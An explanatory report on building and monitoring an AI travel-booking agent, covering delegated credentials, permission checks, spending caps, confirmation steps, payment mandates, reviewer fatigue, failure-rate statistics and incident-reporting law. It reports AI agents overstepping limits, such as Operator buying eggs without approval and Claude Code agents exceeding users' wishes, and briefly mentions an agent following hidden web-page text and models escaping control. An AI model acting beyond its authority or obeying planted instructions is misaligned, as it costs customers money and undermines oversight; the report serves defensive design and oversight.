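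The agent also needs its own identity. Many people give agents their passwords, according to NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*. If the customer does this, the airline can't distinguish her from the agent, and it may be impossible to establish which of them made a disputed purchase. She also can't shut the agent out without changing her password. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a responsible person or department.

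Delegated authority lets the agent act for the customer without her password. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, she logs in to a service herself and approves the access. The service then issues a token, a digital pass that the agent presents with its requests. An ordinary token works for anyone who steals it, and it may cover something as broad as "make payments". NIST mentions extensions that address both weaknesses. One ties the token to a secret key, so a thief would need the key as well. Another allows detailed limits, such as one economy ticket to London, for at most $600, before midnight on Monday.

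People also shouldn't be able to delegate more authority than they have. If an employer lets someone spend $800 on a trip, that person's agent shouldn't be able to spend $1,500.

A permission check compares each action with the authority delegated to the agent before the action takes effect. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the tools and data that its current task requires. A booking agent, for example, needs neither a card nor a passport number to compare fares. Google and Singaporean agencies, including IMDA, tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases it included irrelevant personal details, sometimes because it assumed that it should pass on everything it knew. A booking agent that did the same would leak passport numbers, so the check should release the number only to the chosen airline's passenger form.

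These checks are harder to apply to an agent that uses an ordinary web browser, because it can click on anything a person can. The company can restrict the agent to approved websites. It can also route every payment through a separate interface that receives the seller and the amount as data, so that a program can check them.

A payroll system described in IMDA's framework combines several of these controls. Each month, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, issues the payroll agent a new credential that specifies which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything else, and the agent sees only reference codes, never salaries or bank details. The booking agent could likewise work with "card 2" instead of a card number. But the payroll agent's transfer limit is total base salary plus a margin. If salaries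 come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay people by $25,000 without exceeding the limit.

NIST is working on the same problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to link each of its actions to a person's authorisation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and plans to publish further material on a rolling basis, according to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

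The project starts with agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The booking agent belongs in both groups, because the travel company controls its identity and permissions but to an airline it is an outside agent. NIST acknowledges that consumer uses are harder and says the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, is at an early stage with agent credentials tied to individual users. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is easy.

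### Spending caps

The customer's $600 limit and the company's $1,500 limit each apply to a single purchase, so neither would stop an agent from buying the same $600 ticket repeatedly. To prevent this, the payment service must keep a running total of spending for each request, and check and update that total in one operation. Otherwise, if two payments arrive at the same moment, the service could check both against a total of zero and approve both.

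The company also needs a control for stalled payment pages, because an agent that tries again may buy the same ticket twice. The company's software can give each booking a unique reference and send it with every payment attempt. If the first payment succeeded, a payment service that supports such references recognises the second attempt and returns the original receipt without charging the card again. The software has to create the reference, because an agent might make up a new one for each attempt, and the service could then charge the card twice.

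A cap limits the size of a loss, but it doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right ticket. The $590 fare is within the customer's limit even though it relies on a false student discount, while the legitimate $640 fare exceeds the limit.

### The confirmation step and the Operator purchase

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The search required his logins for grocery delivery services. He had asked only for a price comparison, but Operator bought the eggs, for a total of $31.43 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI had said in its announcement, quoted by Futurism, that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order.

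OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". "Occasionally" suggests that this was not the only case, and that the confirmation safeguard depended at least partly on the model's own judgement. *Introducing Operator* says the agent also returns control to the user when it gets stuck, but that didn't help here because Operator could complete the purchase without getting stuck.

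A spending cap probably wouldn't have prevented the purchase either, since $31.43 is an ordinary grocery bill. Allowing the agent to search but not buy would have prevented it. So would a payment system that rejected every order the user hadn't approved, regardless of what the model decided.

For the booking agent, the company's software could issue a single-use approval code when the customer presses "pay". The code would work only for the flight, date, passenger and price the customer approved. The software should fill in the confirmation screen from the airline's booking data, because if the agent wrote it, the agent could repeat its own mistake, such as offering "your Tuesday flight" when the plane leaves on Wednesday.

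IMDA recommends blocking actions by default when no one is available to approve them. A customer who is asleep may therefore miss a cheap fare. IMDA also suggests letting users set their own thresholds, so she could let the agent buy anything below $300 without asking.

### What payment protocols record

Airlines, banks and card networks don't see the customer's conversation with the agent, so they need other evidence of what she authorised. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide that evidence through signed digital documents called mandates. An Intent Mandate sets conditions for purchases the agent makes in her absence, such as a price limit and an expiry time. A Cart Mandate records her approval of a specific basket and price. A Payment Mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether she was present. If someone later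 changes her limit from $600 to $900, the signature no longer matches the document.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly helps merchants recognise legitimate agents. An approved agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests. The airline's website verifies the signature, so the airline can admit the booking agent while blocking unknown bots. Each signature is valid only briefly and for a particular website, and it shows whether the agent is browsing or buying. The agent can also pass on details that help the airline recognise the customer. Mastercard is working on a rival service, Agent Pay, according to AARP.

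None of these records can show that the purchase was a good one. Suppose a customer has a noon appointment in London, and her mandate allows any flight that reaches a London airport by noon for at most $600. One flight costs $420 and lands at ten, close to the city. Another costs $590, lands at 11:55 at an airport ninety minutes out of town, and earns the travel company a higher commission. Either purchase would comply with the mandate and leave a complete record, but the second flight would make her miss the appointment. The records also can't show that she understood the conditions she signed.

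In a dispute, the signatures would still help show that a $640 ticket exceeded her authority, though who bears the loss depends on law and contract.

### Records and reversal

The payment record also doesn't show how the agent made its choice. The company's own log should include the customer's request, the agent's version, each tool call, the result of each check, the confirmation screen and the payment reference. Without this log, the company might learn that a customer had flown to the wrong airport but not whether the model misread her request or the airline's website returned false data. The company can also use the log later to help estimate failure rates.

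The agent shouldn't be able to alter or delete the log. The log should also include the agent's written reasoning, which is only weak evidence of how it made its choice.

Reversing a booking limits the damage from mistakes that got past the other controls. If customers notice half of the wrong tickets in time and get full refunds, the expected loss falls from $2,000 to $1,000 a month, although the agent still makes ten wrong bookings. Where an airline allows it, the company can reserve a seat and pay several hours later, which gives the customer time to object.

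The time available to undo a booking may be short. In the United States, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation within 24 hours. This rule covers only bookings made directly with the airline at least seven days before departure, so it may not help someone who has to be in London on Tuesday. Nobody can take back a passport number that the agent has sent to the wrong website, so the permission check has to prevent that mistake.

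### Whether people check what they approve

The confirmation step depends on the customer's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission requests, and that people who get many requests stop paying close attention. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the 93% alone doesn't show that users are careless. If the booking agent gets one booking in 1,000 wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of its purchases.

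The same difficulty affects IMDA's suggestion to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically, but an employee who reviews 1,000 bookings has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, so a month without rejections would be normal. Response times, which IMDA also suggests tracking, are more informative, since nobody can read a four-leg itinerary in one second. The company could also plant known errors among the bookings, as it would to test an AI grader. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons.

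In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a summary of the study. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have approved fewer individual steps and relied more on interrupting the agent when something looked wrong.

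Growing trust is only one possible reason. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. None of these figures shows how many of the agent's errors users caught.

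Stepping in also works better for programming than for travel, because a programmer can often undo an edit, but many tickets are non-refundable.

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) gives more direct evidence about attention, though from a different task. People who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained a tool, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The booking agent's errors would be ten times rarer than the tools in the one-in-100 case.

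An agent that asks for permission too often can train its users to click "allow" without thinking. NIST compares frequent requests to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one.

### What confirmation does to the failure rate

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors at first but only 40% when tired. If the agent gets one booking in 1,000 wrong, the failure rate after review is

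0.001 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, at first, and

0.001 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,670, when they are tired.

Tired reviewers still cut wrong tickets from ten a month to six, but fresh ones would cut them to two. A customer who books four trips a year is unlikely to tire of this agent's requests alone, though she may get many more from other agents. An employee who approves trips for a large company could get hundreds of requests a week.

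Reviewer fatigue matters more if the company relies on review to meet its limit. If an agent gets one booking in 200 wrong, fresh reviewers would catch just enough errors to meet the limit of one in 1,000, but tired reviewers would let through three times that many. A short trial before launch would probably measure only fresh reviewers.

Asking for confirmation less often can help. Suppose a program flags the riskiest 5% of bookings, such as those with ambiguous dates or unusual prices, and these contain 60% of the errors. The table uses assumed values of 30 seconds per confirmation and $200 per wrong ticket.

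| Who confirms what | Requests a month | Wrong tickets left | Time spent | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 0 | 10 | None | $0 |
| Fresh reviewers, every booking | 10,000 | 2 | 83 hours | $1,600 |
| Tired reviewers, every booking | 10,000 | 6 | 83 hours | $800 |
| Fresh reviewers, riskiest 5% | 500 | 5.2 | 4 hours | $960 |

Selective review leaves slightly fewer wrong tickets than having tired reviewers check everything, and it takes a twentieth of the time. This holds only if the program selects more than half of all errors and the shorter list keeps reviewers alert, so the company has to test both conditions. Reviewers would do much better if they could check everything and stay alert.

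Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also bases its requests for approval on risk, according to IMDA. By default, it reads files without asking but needs approval to change them. It may also ask again about a kind of command the user has already allowed if the new command looks suspicious.

A second model could also approve actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't lead it to a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system prompts the user or stops. Anthropic found that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto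 mode is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approving model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Travel requests can be just as ambiguous. A customer who writes "sort out my London trip" may or may not want the agent to cancel her non-refundable hotel. Another model can only guess, so it makes sense for the agent to ask her.

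## Monitoring agents in use and re-testing after changes

Once the booking agent is on sale, the travel company gathers evidence much faster than it did in testing. The agent completes 10,000 bookings a month, more than three times as many as in the company's main test. These bookings come from real customers, so the company no longer has to assume that its test requests resembled theirs. But real bookings don't come with known correct results to check against, and the agent, its tools and its customers keep changing while the company collects the evidence.

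### From incidents to failure rates

A report of one wrong ticket shows only that something went wrong once. To calculate a rate, the company also needs to know how many bookings the agent made under the same conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend a log that links each task to the system's configuration, its exposure, its actions and their consequences. For the booking agent, an entry might contain the following:

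| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Return flight to London for one adult | Compare failure rates between kinds of trip |
| System version | Model of 4 May, prompt 31, airline interface 7 | Separate the present agent's failures from older ones |
| Exposure | 340 bookings on this version that day | Divide failures by use |
| Action | Paid for Wednesday's flight instead of Tuesday's | Find the step that failed |
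| Severity | Moderate, a $600 ticket | Check the limit for each severity class |
| Correction | Refund, and a date check in the next version | Find out whether the repair worked |

The company has to log the version for successful bookings too, so that it can compare error rates. Suppose a new version of the agent made nine of the last ten wrong tickets but also 95% of the bookings over the same period. Its error rate would be lower than the older versions' rate.

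Such a log is hard to put together. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It reports that practitioners had trouble combining logs from systems spread over many machines. In the example, the AI company has the model's records, the payment service has the charges and the airline has the ticket, so all three need a common booking reference.

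The report sorts monitoring into six categories. For the booking agent, these would cover whether it still buys the right tickets (functionality), whether its connections stay available (operations), whether customers understand its confirmations (human factors), whether attackers can manipulate it (security), whether it follows the law (compliance) and how it affects society (large-scale impacts). The failure rate belongs mainly to the first category. Rao and colleagues collected both opinions and published findings, so their report shows what practitioners lack but not how common each problem is.

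One barrier they list for functionality is missing "ground truth", meaning correct answers to compare results with. In live use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. A customer who books in March for July may not notice the wrong airport until July. If only half of wrong tickets are reported within a month, ten wrong tickets will look like five at first, and the latest month will usually look like the best. The company should assign each failure to the month of the booking and estimate how many reports are still to come.

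Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate nowcasting. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, described an attempt to apply it to AI incidents in general and concluded that it was possible but very hard. The travel company's task is easier because it knows how many tickets it sold and when its customers will fly.

Some customers will never notice a failure, such as a false student discount that no airline checks. Complaints may also rise even if the agent is no worse, because the company has redesigned its confirmation email and customers notice more failures. Employees could check a random 500 bookings a month by hand. If one booking in 1,000 has a failure, they would find about six in a year, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely but enough to show that customers had reported, say, only two of the six.

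### When a bad month is evidence of a problem

Suppose the company does find every wrong ticket. At its limit of one in 1,000, the agent would average ten failures a month, but the number would vary. If failures are independent, the probability of exactly k failures is very nearly

P(k) = e^(−10) × 10^k / k!.

For an agent that exactly meets the limit, the probability of 14 or more failures in a month is about 0.14, or about one month in seven, so 14 failures are weak evidence of a problem. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.0035, or one month in 24 years, so 20 failures are strong evidence that the agent is over the limit.

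The company also has to consider what each alarm would miss:

| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting a doubled failure rate in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 failures | 83% | 93% |
| 20 failures | 4% | 53% |

It could use both levels, reading the individual records at 14 failures and restricting the agent at 20. It also shouldn't wait for the end of the month. If a program compares each ticket with the customer's request immediately, three wrong tickets within the same clock hour would justify stopping the agent, since independent failures would produce this only about once in 250 years. A single critical failure should also stop the agent.

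### Clustered failures and the self-driving records

One redesigned airline page can cause several wrong tickets at once, so an agent that averages ten failures a month may have many quiet months and a few very bad ones. The table uses the negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts, to compare independent failures with clustered ones, with an average of ten failures in every row.

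| Variance of the monthly count | Chance of 14 or more failures | Chance of 20 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| As independence predicts | 14% | 0.35% |
| Twice as large | 20% | 3.1% |
| Three times as large | 23% | 5.9% |

When failures cluster, a month with 20 failures is between 9 and 17 times as likely as calculated by the simple test. The company should still investigate, but may find that the failures came from one bad hour rather than a general decline in the agent's performance.

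The self-driving records that Pan and colleagues analysed show that clustering can also create an apparent trend. For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven × e^(α + βt).

If β is negative, disengagements per mile are falling. The 95% ranges below come from their estimates, adjusted for the extra variation.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month | 95% range |
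|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most of the 479 disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but its rate was seven times as high.

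Waymo's β was −0.021, which corresponds to a fall in its disengagement rate of about 2% a month. If the disengagements had been independent, the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) would have been 0.011, and a drop of almost two standard errors would look like modest progress. But the monthly counts had 2.03 times the variance that independence predicts, which multiplies the standard error by √2.03, to about 0.016. With this larger error, the trend can't be distinguished from zero. A real fall of 2% a month would have reduced the rate by nearly 40% over the two years, so the correction affects a claim Waymo might well have wanted to make.

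Pan and colleagues point out that their method adjusts for the extra variation but doesn't explain it. Changes in routes or the fleet could be responsible. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because they don't include hazardous driving where nobody takes over. Customer complaints similarly miss the booking agent's mistakes that nobody reports.

### The corrective-action cycle

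Engineers call the organised use of such records a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Suppose the booking agent buys 14 wrong tickets in May. The company would then go through four steps:

1. **Report.** Employees log all 14 failures in the same format, including those that customers have already forgiven.
2. **Analyse.** Six of the tickets have a common cause. One airline has changed how it displays dates, and the agent books 3 April instead of 4 March.
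3. **Correct.** Engineers add a program that compares the date in the airline's booking data with the customer's request before payment. Refunds are necessary too, but they don't prevent the next wrong ticket.
4. **Verify.** The engineers repeat the six failed bookings, test other trips with that airline, and run some ordinary bookings in case the repair has broken something else. They then compare failure rates before and after the repair.

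The last step can reveal unwelcome side effects, such as a badly written date check that rejects every overnight flight because the flight lands the day after it departs. Someone also has to be responsible for the cycle. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who should remedy incidents, which Rao and colleagues list as an open question.

Reliability growth means that the failure rate per unit of exposure falls as an organisation finds and repairs faults. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues count retraining, revising a policy and tightening a permission check as repairs.

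A fall in monthly failures is weak evidence that the agent has become more reliable. Suppose June has nine wrong tickets, down from 14 in May. If the failure rate had stayed the same, May would still have at least 14 of the 23 failures about 20% of the time. The company is also more likely to make repairs after a bad month, and an ordinary month usually follows a bad one anyway. Even if the repair did nothing and the agent's failure rate was exactly at its limit, June would have an 86% chance of fewer than 14 failures.

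The company learns more by tracking the specific fault. Suppose the six wrong dates occurred in 300 bookings with that airline, a rate of 2%, and the next 300 contain none. If the rate were still 2%, 300 bookings in a row without a wrong date would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The date check has very probably worked, even though the agent's overall failure rate remains uncertain.

### Which changes need which tests

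Every repair also makes some of the old evidence obsolete. Even 60,000 bookings on four earlier models may provide little evidence about a fifth. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts after any change, but they don't specify how much testing each change needs. Rao and colleagues list the criteria for re-evaluation as another open question.

One reasonable approach is to ask which claims in the assurance case depend on the part that changed. For the travel company, that might lead to a schedule like this:

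| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Nearly everything, including the agent's confidence ratings and its resistance to hidden instructions | The full 3,000 bookings, the excluded trips and simulated attacks |
| New prompt | Possibly unrelated behaviour as well as the intended change | All past failures and several hundred ordinary bookings, or the full set if the instructions on choosing or paying change |
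| Airline website or interface | Bookings with that airline | Its date formats, fares, passenger forms and stalled payments |
| Higher spending limit or new permission | The severity of a failure, and the controls that contain it | Simulated runaway purchases and forbidden actions |
| Memory or stored data | Bookings for returning customers | Expired passports, contradictory notes and deleted details |
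| New routes or customers | The match between the tests and real use | A random sample of the new requests |

In the last row, the agent hasn't changed. The company might notice that requests for three or more passengers have risen from 1% to 10% before the December holidays. It can detect this kind of drift from the requests alone, before it knows whether any tickets are wrong.

Using the lighter tests depends on a judgement that the change is small. Running the full set after every change would avoid that judgement, but if the company changed something every week, it would need 156,000 test bookings a year, more than the 120,000 it makes for customers. It could combine changes into monthly releases, but repairs would be slower and it would be harder to trace a new fault to one change.

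A gradual release limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. If the new version handles 5% of bookings for a month, it makes 500 bookings. That is too few to detect a rise in failures from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, but a version that fails once in 50 bookings would produce about ten wrong tickets instead of the 200 it would produce in a full release. The company also has to keep the old version available so that it can switch back.

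### Silent updates by the model's supplier

This schedule works only if the travel company knows that something has changed. Without announcing it, the AI company might replace the model but keep its name, adjust its safety filters or alter the software that runs it. The travel company's log would then show the same version before and after. Participants in NIST's workshops described vendors' rapid releases as a difficulty and complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring".

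A contract can require advance notice of changes, and some suppliers offer dated versions of a model that customers can keep using. Neither is a complete solution. The supplier will eventually retire the dated version, and a promise to keep the model fixed may not cover the filters around it.

The company can also run the same test bookings every day. Pan and colleagues mention errors on such "sentinel" cases as a sign of drift. Easy bookings make poor sentinels, because 200 of them would produce one failure every five days at the normal rate, and the company would need weeks to notice if that rate doubled. The company could instead use 200 difficult bookings, of which the agent usually completes half. An unchanged agent would complete 80 or fewer on at most about 0.3% of days, or roughly once a year. Such a result would be a good reason to run the full test, though it wouldn't show that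 more customers are getting wrong tickets.

The supplier, by contrast, knows when it changed the model but usually can't tell that a customer landed at the wrong airport. Research that Rao and colleagues cite found that developers don't know how others use their models unless deployers share the information. Privacy law and confidentiality agreements may prevent the travel company from sharing complete logs, but it could still send the supplier the date, model version and type of each failure, without names or passport numbers.

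### Who has to report failures

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime (Article 72) and to report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73). The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider.

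The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. Large developers have separate duties:

| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
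| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrections | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The law firm Jones Walker gives the range of deadlines for Article 73, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55. A November 2026 summary of the RAISE Act by The Paypers, a payments news site, gives the deadlines in the two American laws and reports that a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. California's law targets catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone.

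None of these rules would require the travel company to report ten wrong tickets a month, or even 200, because the agent probably isn't high-risk and the company doesn't develop frontier models. If the agent exposed a European customer's passport number, data protection law, rather than these rules, would generally require the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours. The AI company may have to report a catastrophe involving its model, but not an update that doubles the number of wrong tickets.

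Voluntary guidance covers more, though still not every failure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unauthorised financial transactions are an example. But if the agent spends $4,000 because it followed hidden text on a hotel's web page, that isn't primarily a control incident, since an attacker instructed it. An honest mistake about a date probably isn't one either. A company that logged only control incidents would therefore miss most of its wrong tickets.

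The same guidance defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. A runaway purchase that the spending cap blocks could qualify, and the company should count these attempts. When it designed the cap, it assumed the agent would attempt a runaway purchase about once every eight years. If that rate were right, two attempts in the first year would be less than 1% likely, so they would be strong evidence that the cap has to be more reliable than planned.

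NIST is still working out what further guidance organisations need. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which covers a May workshop with more than 400 participants. They discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The report identifies areas for future work, including evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities would help the travel company most, because it and its supplier each hold half of the evidence about a silent update. But consumer losses may not be the first priority, because NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a presentation at the workshop, proposed that guidance on misuse and malfunction should focus particularly on national security and public safety.

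The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry association of AI developers, warned the workshop against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also cautions that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. FMF's members have an interest in longer deadlines, but the concern about short ones is reasonable. A company can often establish within 72 hours that 200 customers have wrong tickets, but not necessarily why. The EU Act deals with this by allowing an incomplete first report and a full one later.

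### What public incident databases can't show

Public databases collect many failures that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, whose parent organisation McGregor directs, had 6,173 reports by May 2026, and several reports can concern the same incident. Anyone can submit a report, and people review the submissions. The database is a good source of causes that a team preparing a failure mode analysis might not have considered, such as those behind Operator's unapproved purchase of eggs.

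The number of incidents alone doesn't show which agent is safer. Suppose a database lists 30 incidents for an agent that has made 3 million bookings and five for an agent that has made 100,000. The second agent has fewer incidents but five times the rate. Trends can mislead in the same way. If reported incidents double while use triples, the reported rate has fallen by a third.

Accounting for exposure wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the share of failures that people report also varies. A participant in NIST's workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The egg purchase happened to a newspaper columnist, and most people with an unwanted grocery order would have just asked for a refund. If journalists lost interest in shopping agents, reports could fall even if the agents hadn't improved.

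McGregor proposes judging safety on a "miles traveled basis" by estimating separately whether harm and exposure are rising. If harm falls while exposure grows, the technology has become safer per use. If both rise, actual numbers are needed to tell whether it has become safer. Pan and colleagues would use incident narratives only to classify causes. They found no public repository that records agents' failures in the field together with the agents' exposure and versions.

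The companies that run agents have those numbers, but they also have a reason to keep them private. McGregor points out that records used to improve a product can also become evidence in a liability case. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) suggests a mandatory federal repository for first-hand reports, modeled on aviation, with a channel for anonymous ones. The repository would also need data on how much agents are used in order to calculate failure rates. The travel company could report each quarter how many bookings each version of its agent handled and how many wrong tickets fell into each severity class, without identifying customers.

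## What consumers can rely on when an agent acts for them

Most of the work that the frameworks call for takes place inside organisations. The travel company has test results, logs and a contract with its supplier, while its customer has only a confirmation email. She sees neither the 3,000 test bookings nor the list of wrong tickets, and four trips a year are too few for her to learn the failure rate herself. She could still have good reason to trust the agent if it signalled when it was likely to be wrong, the company published its results, an outsider tested the agent on her behalf, or she had a legal way to get her money back.

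### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score on a flight confirmation, such as "95% confident", helps only if people act on it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions together with AI systems, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict people's decisions to switch. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question worked better, increasing appropriate switching by 12%. A booking agent could give a similar explanation, such as "lands at 10:05, and you asked for noon", which the customer can check against her request. She can't do that with "I compared 40 flights and chose the best one".

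Other results are less encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, about 200 people in total, who received AI advice with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or no explanation. The groups were about equally confident in their decisions, at 5.7 to 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their confidence was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high rather than low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct rather than incorrect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question.

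How much harm this does depends on the failure rate. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tickets a month, and an explanation raises the share that customers accept unchecked from 80% to 90%, for right and wrong tickets alike. If one ticket in 1,000 is wrong, customers skip 999 more needless checks a month and one more useful one, which may be worthwhile. But the same explanation could raise acceptance just as much for an agent that gets one ticket in ten wrong, and customers would then skip 100 more useful checks a month.

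*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that taking part in an agent's work didn't bring people's trust closer to the agent's actual performance. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks in a simulation, including flight booking and card payments. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, correct its actions, do both or do neither. On the three riskier tasks, where every initial plan was flawed, a score for how well trust matched the quality of the plan was between 0.03 and 0.27 out of 1. Where the initial plans were sound, it was between 0.75 and 0.97. Participants mostly trusted any plan that looked plausible, so their trust matched the plan's quality much better when the plan was good.

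In one task, the agent had to choose an itinerary and often picked one that didn't match the description. It got the right result in 3% to 6% of cases when people couldn't correct its actions, and in 22% or 23% when they could. Some participants also made sound plans worse by editing them. Agents have improved since then. People might also check more carefully when booking their own holiday, since participants received a bonus of only £0.05 for each correct result.

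Whether people notice an agent's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. A ticket to the wrong airport is a similar hidden defect, because the payment goes through and the seat exists.

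A full record of the agent's steps doesn't solve the problem. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long lists of an agent's actions, while summaries could hide the errors. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a new interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The travel company would probably help its customers more by making errors visible. For example, an ordinary program could compare the ticket with the request and display in red, above the payment button, "You asked to arrive by 12:00. This flight lands at 12:40."

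### What makers of agents publish

A customer who can't judge a single booking might still choose a good agent if she could compare failure rates, but very little information is currently available to compare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents up to the end of 2025. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card, a document on safety testing, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine, often without any safety results.

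Two case studies by Staufer and colleagues show how safeguards for shoppers differ between agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, and has its own system card. Once a user started Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, it continued without asking for such approvals, and the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it. A shopper who tried both agents on an easy task might not notice these differences.

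Missing documents don't prove that a company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues used public material and did not test the agents. They invited every developer to submit corrections, but only four sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised products, so the travel company's agent would not qualify.

A short label could be more useful to customers than a long system card. For the booking agent, it might contain the following invented entries:

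| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent can book | Economy flights on 20 listed airlines, up to $1,500, no transit visas |
| Wrong tickets | 10 in 10,000 bookings last quarter, or one customer in 250 a year at four trips each |
| Severe failures | 1 in the last 60,000 bookings |
| Requests handed back | 4 in 100 |
| How the company counts failures | Complaints, plus a check of 500 random bookings a month |
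| Version and last outside test | Version of 4 May, tested in June |
| Who pays the company | A $20 fee from the customer, and commission from 6 of the 20 airlines |
| If the ticket is wrong | Full refund within 10 days, and a person to call |

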